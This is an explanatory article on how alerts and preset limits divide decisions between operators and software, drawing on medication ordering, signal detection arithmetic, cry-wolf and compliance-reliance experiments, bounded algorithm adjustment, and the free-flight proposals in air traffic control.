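# Alerts and Operator Autonomy Within Agreed Limits in Decision Support Systems

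## How limits and alerts divide work between a person and a system

A decision support system is software that helps a person choose what to do, such as which drug to order or which way to turn an aircraft. Many such systems recommend an action in every case. Others leave the decision to the person doing the work, the operator, and interrupt only at a limit, which is a boundary set before the work begins. An alert is a signal that someone or something has crossed the limit or is about to. Alerts from bedside devices are usually called "alarms", a term many laboratory studies also use.

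Hospital ordering software can let a methotrexate order through or stop it with an alert, depending on how often the patient is to take the drug. Methotrexate treats cancers and also autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and patients with arthritis take it once a week. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors, advises hospitals to make "weekly" the default in their ordering software. In a hospital that follows ISMP's advice, a weekly order for a patient with arthritis goes through with no message. If the doctor picks "daily" out of habit, because so many other drugs are taken daily, the software stops the order until the doctor confirms a cancer diagnosis that would justify it. ISMP has received reports of harm and death from accidental daily dosing since 1996, and the 2026 edition of its *Targeted Medication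 Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still lists the error. The limit applies only to daily methotrexate without a cancer diagnosis, so the doctor still decides whether methotrexate is the right drug.

### Recommending, commenting and blocking

In the most familiar arrangement, the system proposes an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, calls this the AI-first workflow and contrasts it with a human-first workflow, in which the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing a recommendation. In the studies it reviews, people working AI-first were faster and more confident, while people who decided first relied less on wrong recommendations. In both workflows, the person has to weigh a recommendation on every case.

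In an alerting system, by contrast, the person acts and usually hears nothing. Researchers call this critiquing when the program examines the person's own decision and comments only on what it finds wrong. In management by exception, a related idea from the study of supervision, a supervisor lets other people or machines act and steps in only when something departs from the norm. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, the automation flies and the pilot steps in, the reverse of the methotrexate case, where software checks the doctor. The survey contrasts this with management by consent, under which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees.

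The system can also enforce a hard limit by blocking any action that would cross it. The operator may cross a soft limit after seeing an alert, and doing so is called an override. Hospital staff usually call these limits "hard stops" and "soft stops", but they use the terms loosely. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, while a hard stop either prevents the action entirely or allows it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, a "hard stop" is any message that the prescriber must answer before moving on. By this report's definition, such a message is a soft limit if clicking "yes" is enough to proceed.

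The choice between a hard and a soft limit depends on whether one expects more mistakes from the operator or from the limit. A hard limit works even when the operator is tired or has stopped reading messages. But if the limit is wrong for a particular patient, the operator can't act on what they know about that patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions a nearly hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment. The methotrexate rule avoids most of this difficulty because its legitimate exception is easy to name and the software can prompt the operator about it, but few exceptions in medicine are that simple.

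### What a limit measures and who sets it

Some limits apply to the operator's action. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a programmed rate, can compare each entry with a stored range. Michelle Mandrack of ISMP explains in *TJC Offers Tips to Boost Smart Infusion Pump Safety* that the range may cover dose, rate, concentration or duration. The check happens before the drug can cause harm, but it depends on what the nurse has typed, so the pump gives no alert when a dose is within the range but meant for a different patient.

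Other limits apply to the state of the process, regardless of what caused it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the conflict alert used by air traffic controllers in the United States. The software projects the positions of two aircraft forward over a fixed look-ahead time and calculates the distance between them at each projected point. The alert activates if any of these distances is equal to or smaller than the required separation, even if the controller has done nothing to bring the aircraft closer.

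A limit can also mark departure from an agreed plan. In air traffic control, a conformance monitor compares an aircraft's behaviour with the plan its crew and the controller have agreed. The operator is free to fly the plan, and the monitor issues an alert when the aircraft strays too far from it. The limit's usefulness depends on the plan, since an aircraft can deviate harmlessly or follow a bad plan exactly. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists excessive false and nuisance alerts among the hazards of these monitors, along with controllers failing to notice a deviation because no alert came.

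Different bodies set limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines the minimum separation between aircraft, which varies with the airspace, the altitude and the type of aircraft. Hospitals choose the dose ranges in their own infusion pumps. In North Carolina, the state legislature limited opioid prescriptions through the STOP Act, and health care administrators then had to build the law into their record systems. They could choose from four options: a passive notice, a soft stop, a message that required a response, and an order form with the permitted number of days already filled in. Where to set a limit and what happens when someone reaches it are therefore separate decisions that different people may make, and the doctors who work within the limit may have made neither.

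### Hits, misses and the threshold

Whoever sets a limit has to decide how much evidence of danger should trigger an alert. The standard tool for this decision is signal detection theory, which sorts every case into one of four outcomes. When danger is present, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no danger, an alert is a false alert ("false alarm" in the theory) and silence is a correct silence ("correct rejection").

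A decision support system can reduce its evidence about each case to a single score and activate an alert when that score reaches a threshold. Dangerous cases tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. A low threshold sets a tight limit and catches nearly all the dangerous cases, but it also flags many safe ones. Raising the threshold loosens the limit, which reduces false alerts but increases misses. As long as the groups overlap, moving the threshold cannot reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

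Greater sensitivity can reduce both missed dangers and unnecessary alerts. Sensitivity is the distance between the scores of dangerous cases and those of safe cases. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, F is the share of safe cases that do, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Better information raises d′. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety site, gives the example of drugs that can damage the kidneys. Software that reads the patient's kidney tests can limit its alerts to patients at high risk.

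Designers of safety systems usually choose a low alert threshold to avoid misses. In air traffic, a miss can end in a collision, while a false alert leads to a glance at the screen or an unnecessary turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe the FAA's alerts as deliberately conservative for this reason.

A conflict alert that activates too late to prevent a loss of separation counts as a hit but is of little use, so designers lengthen the look-ahead time. But the further ahead the software projects, the less certain its projections become. Allendoerfer and colleagues imagine two aircraft flying toward the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. Software without access to the flight plan doesn't account for the turn, so it projects a conflict and activates a false alert.

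### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A false alert warns of a danger that is not there. In air traffic control, a tracking error can make one aircraft appear as two targets on the radar screen, and the software then reports a conflict with an aircraft that does not exist.

A nuisance alert activates correctly under its own rule but gives the operator no useful information. Suppose an air traffic controller notices an aircraft descending toward high ground and starts to radio the pilot, and the low-altitude alert activates during the call. The danger is real and the software has worked as designed, but the controller already knew about the danger and is now distracted while giving the instruction.

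The two categories overlap, and sources define them differently. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, classifies alerts by cause. A false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system, including its sensors, and a nuisance alert comes from a system that functions as designed. The alert for the aircraft about to turn is a nuisance alert by that definition, but a false alert in signal detection terms because there was no danger. Both labels are reasonable. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, call an alarm "unnecessary" if it follows the designer's rule but the driver does not need it, and they use "nuisance" to mean something else. They separate the kinds for a practical reason. In their driving simulator, random false alarms reduced trust and compliance, whereas unnecessary alarms, whose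 cause the driver could see, fostered them.

The distinction also matters for repair, because a better sensor prevents alerts about aircraft that aren't there but not alerts about conflicts the controller is already resolving by radio.

### Why most alerts are wrong when danger is rare

The usual measure of an alert's quality is its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on the threshold and the sensitivity, and also on something no designer of alerts controls, which is how often danger occurs. If b is the share of cases that are dangerous, then

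positive predictive value = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b)).

In an example with 1,000 decisions, 10 are unsafe. A tight limit catches 90% of the unsafe decisions but also triggers an alert on 5% of the safe ones. A looser limit catches 70% of the unsafe decisions and triggers an alert on 1% of the safe ones.

| Of 1,000 decisions, 10 unsafe | Tight limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 7 |
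| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| False alerts | about 50 | about 10 |
| Correct silences | about 940 | about 980 |
| Positive predictive value | about 15% | about 41% |

Although the system separates safe from unsafe decisions well, roughly 17 of every 20 alerts under the tight limit are wrong. The 990 safe decisions so outnumber the unsafe ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate will seldom signal a true collision, because collisions are so rare. If half of the 1,000 decisions were unsafe, alerts under the tight limit would be right about 95% of the time. Alerts can therefore be right much more often in laboratory studies, where faults may be more common. In *Effects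 of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products that participants inspected were faulty, and an alarm system with a d′ of 2.6 reached a positive predictive value of 90%. The tight limit in the table has a higher d′, about 2.9, but its positive predictive value is only 15% because unsafe decisions are much rarer.

The looser limit has nearly the same sensitivity, also about 2.9 on the bell-curve model, so the two columns describe roughly one detector at two thresholds. Loosening the limit removes about 40 false alerts but loses 2 hits. If people acted on every alert, the tight limit would be worth keeping whenever one miss did more harm than about 20 false alerts. A fatal overdose is far worse than 20 false alerts that each take a few seconds to read, which explains why tight limits are so common.

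People do not act on every alert, however. They respond less after repeated exposure to alerts that did not matter, an effect called alert fatigue. PSNet describes a hospitalised teenager who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. The software had detected the error, but the overdose still happened, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts.

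The number of unsafe decisions a limit prevents is the number of true alerts it produces multiplied by the share of them that people heed. The tight limit produces 9 true alerts per 1,000 and the looser limit produces 7, so the looser limit prevents more harm if people heed its true alerts more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as often. If doctors act on 30% of the true alerts under the tight limit, they stop 2.7 unsafe decisions per 1,000, and the looser limit does better if they act on at least 39% of its true alerts. If people already heed more than about 78% of the true alerts under the tight limit, the looser limit prevents less harm even if they heed every true alert.

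That gain in response is an assumption that needs testing in each setting. A person who finds 41% of alerts correct will plausibly take them more seriously than one who finds 15% correct. But preventing harm depends on the response to true alerts, and a skilled operator may already be picking those out. In that case, fewer false alerts would save time without preventing much harm. A clinician also receives alerts from many devices and programs in a day, so loosening one limit among dozens may not reduce fatigue.

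The looser limit also lets more unsafe decisions pass without an alert. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance, which is taking the system's silence to mean that all is well. False alerts reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. In the example, about one in 940 decisions that raise no alert is unsafe under the tight limit, compared with about one in 330 under the looser one. An operator is unlikely to notice the change and may keep relying on silence as before.

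Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, concluded from experiments with student pilots that systems prone to misses harm performance and that some extra false alerts are justified. Their result is a reason not to loosen limits too readily. Yet about half of the aircraft in those experiments were on a conflicting course, so even the version with four false alerts for every miss was right in 42 of its 58 two-level alerts, or 72%. People may respond quite differently to an alert that is right 15% of the time.

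## Experiments on false alarms, trust and limited freedom to deviate

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Much of the early work on it came from the Israeli psychologist Breznitz, whose experiments appear in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one experiment, participants expecting an electric shock received three successive warnings and had three minutes in which they could act to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted immediately after the first warning, so the later warnings prompted little further action. Breznitz thought the timing of the decision might explain how protective action relates to fear, and he controlled that timing through the instructions in his next experiment.

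Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how closely people's responses to alarms follow the alarms' reliability. In the study, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding psychomotor task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the article, that an alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

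Probability matching would favour looser limits. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the alerts' positive predictive value is 15% under the tight limit and 41% under the looser one. Doctors who heeded alerts at those rates, and could not tell true alerts from false ones, would heed about 1.4 of the 9 true alerts under the tight limit and 2.9 of the 7 under the looser one, so the looser limit would prevent about twice as much harm. But doctors can usually check the patient's chart, and the opportunity to check changes people's behaviour a great deal.

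### When ignoring an alarm is rational

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who cannot check an alarm. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because most of those responses go to false alarms.

Ignoring every alarm is still a mistake if a missed danger does much more harm than a wasted response. If p is the alarm's positive predictive value, M the harm that responding to a true alarm prevents and C the cost of responding to a false one, then responding pays when

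p × M > (1 − p) × C.

If M is 20 times C, responding is worthwhile whenever p is above about 5%. If M and C are equal, p must exceed 50%. An alarm that is right 15% of the time is therefore worth responding to in the first case but not in the second.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people who played the operators of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. The experimenters varied how common faults were to create five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were right. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring an alarm earned more points on average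 than following it when fewer than half of alarms were right.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all, including one student for whom 90% of alarms were false. As a group, these 35 students completed more chemical orders than students with more reliable alarms, since ignoring alarms left them more time for arithmetic.

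In the second experiment, 80 other students could check the alarms by opening an image of the container, which always showed its true state, but this took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block of trials. Most students checked almost every alarm, and those with the least reliable alarms reached 98% correct decisions. Checking left less time for the other task, however, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible.

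A third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, which made little difference. In the fourth, participants had an additional task, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. Three of the 12 people whose alarms were right 10% of the time ignored more than 90% of the alarms. False alarms alone therefore did not make people stop responding; it also mattered whether they could check the alarms and how much other work they had.

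A clinician who skips an alert after weighing its record and one who no longer reads alerts look the same in a count of overrides. The first should start responding again if the alert becomes more reliable or easier to check. Fatigue is harder to reverse, because a person who has stopped reading alerts will also miss the improved one. Participants in the plant experiments seemed to behave more like the first clinician. They knew the alarm's exact record before the main trials began, and in the second experiment they ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, whereas fatigue would have led them to ignore more. But each block in the first experiment lasted about 13 minutes, so the results cannot rule out fatigue after months of exposure. Testing for that requires evidence from real workplaces, such as nurses' response times or radar recordings of how controllers respond.

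### Whether false alarms also damage reliance

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. He argued that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance, because compliance should depend on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct. If Meyer is right, a designer who lowers the alarm threshold accepts slower responses to alarms, but operators can safely attend to other work while the system is silent.

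Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no automated aid, and each of the others had an aid with a different error record. The experimenters told students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

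| Aid | Failures caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 normal trials | Students' response time after a true alarm | Students' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students responded to alerts from the miss-prone aid as fast as to alerts from a perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond as they did with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms as real, and they detected failures less accurately than students who had no aid.

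To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at joystick errors early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge during that time. Average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the aid prone to false alarms, while the groups with a perfect aid or none averaged between 98 and 131. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but error was clearly higher with the aid prone to false alarms than with the perfect one. This result is hard to reconcile with Meyer's account, because students seem to have kept watching the gauge even though the aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure.

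Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may capture attention, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust everything the aid does. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, but doubt this because prepared students should have decided faster. However, preparing made sense in this experiment because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and a prepared student could still take time to double-check an alarm. An aid that sounds in nine out of ten trials may therefore disrupt attention in ways that an aid with rarer false alarms would not.

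In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights with aids that were 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Consistent with the joystick results, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks. Dixon and colleagues caution, however, that the study had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

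In contrast, the student pilots studied by Wickens and Colcombe tracked better when the alert threshold was lower. Their tracking error fell from about 274 to 245, which suggests that they relied more on the system's silence when it missed fewer conflicts. They also responded about a second slower, but only while the flying task was easy. These results fit Meyer's account, though the experiment was not a clean test of it. With the two-level alert, the lower threshold cut misses from 10 to 4 and raised false alerts from 10 to 16, so the benefit of fewer misses could hide any harm from the extra false alerts. The experiment also compared two separate groups of 12 pilots. A dissertation by Colcombe, however, found that aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory.

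The plant experiments give Meyer stronger support. In the group where 90% of alarms were false, 98% of silences were correct, and participants almost never checked a silence. Where 93% of silences were correct, participants checked about 40% of them, although their alarms were right three times as often. These results suggest that people judged silence by how often it had been correct, rather than by how often alarms had been. But Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge contrary evidence from studies in which false alarms affected responses to both alarms and silence. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer himself with Wiczorek and Günzler, tested whether the two responses were independent and is among the studies they list.

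The experiments probably disagree partly because they measured reliance differently. Manzey and colleagues counted deliberate checks that took eight seconds, whereas Dixon and colleagues inferred small shifts of attention from joystick errors. When Dixon's students had to decide whether a silent trial was normal, those using the aid prone to false alarms agreed with 92% of its correct silences, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. False alarms seem to have diverted the students' attention without changing what they concluded from silence. That diversion can still be a problem for a nurse or controller, whose other work needs the attention.

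### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has one or more intermediate levels between silence and a full alarm. These levels could let people respond quickly to a probable danger and finish what they are doing before checking a doubtful one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm had no effect on a tracking task that participants performed at the same time, but it improved their performance on the alarmed task when tracking was difficult.

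Wickens and Colcombe expected a similar benefit for their student pilots but did not find one. In their three-level version, an amber border or the spoken word "traffic" marked a possible conflict, and a red border or "conflict" marked a probable one. The graded alert did not improve the detection of conflicts in either experiment. In the first experiment, it increased average tracking error from about 265 to 282, and most of the increase came from the visual version. Colcombe's dissertation likewise found that graded alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold.

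However, the alert levels in these experiments carried little information. The intermediate alert covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, on either side of the limit, and it was right about half the time. About half of all the aircraft were on a conflicting course anyway, so pilots learned almost nothing from it about whether a conflict was coming. In the second experiment, pilots had a third category to interpret, but the top-level red alert was right in 30 of 42 cases (71%), no better than the 72% for the ordinary two-level alert. A graded alarm whose top level is much more reliable than its middle one could give a different result.

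LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide, over a series of trials, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a recommendation from a decision aid. False alarms reduced trust and led people to make decisions that cost them virtual earnings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, which gives the number of participants as 354, describes this cry-wolf effect as moderate. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decision quality more than reducing false alarms did, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

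The people salting roads could not look up the night's weather in advance, so the probability gave them information they could not get elsewhere, whereas the pilots already had a traffic display. Manzey and colleagues recommend likelihood alarms specifically for situations in which people cannot check an alarm against other information, and cite a 2014 study by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alarms improved decisions in those situations. In hospitals, showing a probability would likely help most with predictions that staff cannot quickly verify from the chart.

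### Trust that matches reliability

Probabilities help people decide how far to trust each warning. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a widely cited review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Attitudes influence behaviour but do not determine it, so a busy operator may follow a system they distrust because they have no time to check it.

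Lee and See argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little don't use it even when it would help them. An alarm that is right 10% of the time warrants little trust, so efforts to raise compliance without improving the alarm would make trust less accurate. Designers can instead improve the alarm or make its record easier to see.

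Lee and See also ask how specific people's trust is to particular situations and parts of a system. The argument over compliance and reliance is largely about this. If people trust an alarm's sound and its silence separately, errors in one need not affect trust in the other. If they form a single impression of the whole device, frequent false alarms will make them doubt its silence too. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation from Old Dominion University, connects the two lines of research, arguing that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust.

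The second plant experiment revealed a bias that calibration alone does not explain. Alarms that are right 10% of the time and alarms that are right 90% of the time leave the same uncertainty, because assuming that the first kind is false or the second kind is true is correct nine times in ten. Yet participants checked almost all alarms of the first kind and most often complied with the second kind without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of acting unnecessarily but not a 10% risk of ignoring a real fault, although the experiment penalised both errors equally. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may find it worse to err by ignoring a system than by following it. Such caution is often appropriate in safety work, but the extra checking takes time from other tasks.

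### Freedom to adjust a forecast within bounds

In the alarm experiments, people made the decision and a machine interrupted them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), an algorithm made a forecast and people could change it only within set limits. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than people do.

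In the first study, 288 participants forecast the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a standardised mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model missed the true score by 17.5 percentiles on average, and chose whether to base their bonus on the model or entirely on their own forecasts. Among participants who would have to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount.

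A second study varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About 70% chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% when they could not adjust the forecasts at all. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared much less about how much they had. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm again.

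Accuracy also improved, mainly because more people used the model, which forecast better than they did. The bound also limits the damage from bad adjustments, because moving a forecast by at most k points can increase its error by at most k points. With a bound of 2, the worst possible adjustments could raise the model's average error from 17.5 to at most 19.5 percentiles. But the bound also prevents people from correcting large mistakes. Someone who knows that a forecast is 40 points too high can lower it by only 2.

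People forecasting test scores for a bonus, like people doing safety work, must decide how far to rely on a system they know is imperfect. But a bad forecast costs a participant only part of a small payment, and errors on 20 students average out. In a hospital, one large error can kill a patient, and good decisions on other patients do not make up for it. Participants also had no special knowledge of the students, whereas a nurse may know that a patient has already reacted badly to a drug. A narrow limit on deviations is least suitable in such cases because it stops the nurse from using that knowledge. Hospital staff also often cannot choose whether to use a system, so a greater willingness to choose it may not lead to better use.

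These experiments are therefore better evidence about acceptance than about safety. They suggest that even slight discretion can make an imperfect system more acceptable, but they do not show where a dose limit should lie. They also tested discretion over a recommendation that people saw every time. A doctor who is alerted only when an order crosses a limit already controls ordinary decisions, so allowing overrides might increase acceptance less.

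Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat that benchmark when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Dietvorst's participants did better with an adjustable model than they would have done alone, but that comparison doesn't show whether their adjustments improved on the model.

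In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often judge clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Many experiments record only whether a person accepted or rejected a recommendation. In practice, a clinician may follow one part of it and not another, depending on how urgent the case is. An incorrect AI diagnosis might also prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, but an experiment would record only that the AI misled the clinician.

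Their criticism applies to alerts too. If a doctor overrides a warning about kidney damage but orders a blood test because of it, a count of overrides treats the case as a failure of compliance, although the alert led to a useful action. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they want experiments to place the system in a realistic workflow and follow the clinician's later tasks and goals. They also warn against transferring results between roles, because a system that gives a second opinion on every case and one that sends occasional alerts may help clinicians in different ways. A realistic test of an alert would record what the doctor did next and what happened to the patient, even when the doctor overrode the alert.

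## Pilots choosing their own routes while controllers handle exceptions

In the mid-1990s, US airlines asked for free flight, in which pilots would choose their own route, altitude and speed, and air traffic controllers would step in only when an aircraft came close to a limit. This arrangement would be much like the one a doctor has with ordering software.

### What free flight proposed

At the time, most airliners followed fixed airways, and pilots needed a controller's approval to change course or altitude. The airways covered only about 5% of the available airspace, as Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) note in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by a National Research Council expert panel, attributes the airlines' frustration to indirect routes, delays or refusals when pilots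 requested changes, and separation distances that had to allow for imprecise radar. With satellite navigation, aircraft could broadcast more precise positions to one another, and pilots could see nearby traffic on a cockpit display.

In 1995 RTCA, a US body in which industry and government work out aviation standards, set out a plan for pilots to choose their own routes. Under the plan, controllers could restrict a flight only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading an airport, keep aircraft out of closed airspace or ensure safety. Each restriction had to be as limited and brief as the problem allowed.

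Two zones around each aircraft would define these limits. If another aircraft entered the inner, protected zone, the two would formally have lost separation. If it entered the larger alert zone, one or both crews would receive advice to manoeuvre, and a controller might receive an alert. Until then, FlightGlobal reported, pilots could in principle manoeuvre freely. Many researchers wanted to define the alert zone by time instead of distance. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close a gap of 20 nautical miles in 75 seconds, whereas an airliner overtaking another by 30 knots takes 40 minutes to close the same gap.

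Supporters disagreed about how much authority controllers should keep. In the freest version, pilots manoeuvred without telling anyone, and the controller watched and stepped in only if danger developed. A more cautious version required pilots to announce each manoeuvre, which the controller could veto. The most conservative version kept the existing system of request and approval, but pilots would make many more requests.

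Letting pilots choose their own routes was expected to save considerable fuel and time. The National Research Council cites simulated cross-country flights that used 6% less fuel or, for the same fuel, arrived 15 minutes earlier on average. But other simulations suggested that aircraft could lose much of the time they saved en route when they queued near busy airports. In an existing programme that let airlines file preferred routes, several aircraft sometimes chose the same route and slowed each other down, and controllers had to send some of them back to the original route.

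### From factory reports to supervisory control

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the controller's proposed role to management by exception, an idea that engineers were discussing by the 1880s. Frederick Taylor, who promoted the "scientific management" of factories, recommended in 1911 that an assistant review all reports before the manager saw them. The assistant would point out departures from past averages, both good and bad, so that the manager could see the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy.

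In the 1970s, researchers applied the idea to supervisory control, in which a person oversees automated machinery, with a computer in the assistant's role. Thomas Sheridan described a scale of ten ways to divide the work. At one end the person does everything, and at the other the machine acts without any input from its supervisor. In between, the machine may suggest an action, carry it out once the person approves, carry it out unless the person vetoes it within a short time, or act first and report afterwards. Dekker and Woods object that the scale gives supervisors no guidance on when to move from one level to another.

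Steelworkers had already faced this difficulty. According to a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, supervisors of newly automated plant could see little of what the automation was doing. They did not know how their own actions would combine with its corrections, so they often let problems grow.

Taylor's manager also had more time than a controller. A factory manager who read about a bad week could change a policy the week after, while the National Research Council expected people to have 20 to 30 minutes to deal with some conflicts between aircraft and only a minute or two for others.

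### A radio failure under the new rules

Because free flight did not yet exist anywhere, Dekker and Woods studied it through "future incidents", emergencies that could happen under any air traffic rules. These included turbulence, thunderstorms, loss of cabin pressure and a radio failure, which they describe in most detail. The participants were four working controllers with almost 14 years of experience on average, a pilot with 32 years and a flight dispatcher with 10. Dispatchers plan and follow flights for an airline. The participants prepared by reading mock pages from future handbooks, which the researchers had written to match RTCA's rules.

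The group tried to resolve the incident together, marking possible aircraft movements on a static picture of a radar screen. The researchers set no strict time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many solutions as possible.

The picture showed two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had signalled a radio failure and stopped reporting its altitude just after starting a climb, so its last known altitude, 33,000 feet, was of little use. The aircraft was heading for its airline's home base, and the participants could not agree on whether the crew would continue there or land somewhere nearer. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers for engine data that might show whether the aircraft was climbing, but another objected that this would take too much coordination.

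A controller then proposed to directly control every aircraft in the approaching rush-hour wave and space them five miles apart. Others objected that one person would be responsible for all of them, and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. The group considered asking all pilots to announce their manoeuvres in advance, but a controller busy with an emergency would have no time to listen. Controlling only the leading aircraft seemed risky because the pilots behind them could still turn or climb. A general warning would have been vague, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

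Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything. Another suggested that the approaching pilots would see the aircraft better on their collision avoidance displays. That was doubtful, because the aircraft was no longer reporting its altitude. The group never agreed on an intervention, and the discussion ended with the controllers leaving the problem to the pilots.

### Why early and late intervention are both difficult

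The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each, and these choices depended on one another. A controller who intervenes early cannot yet tell which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to control many of them. This reduces airspace capacity and adds to the controller's workload. Pilots who see no danger may resist, and the controller has little evidence to justify the disruption.

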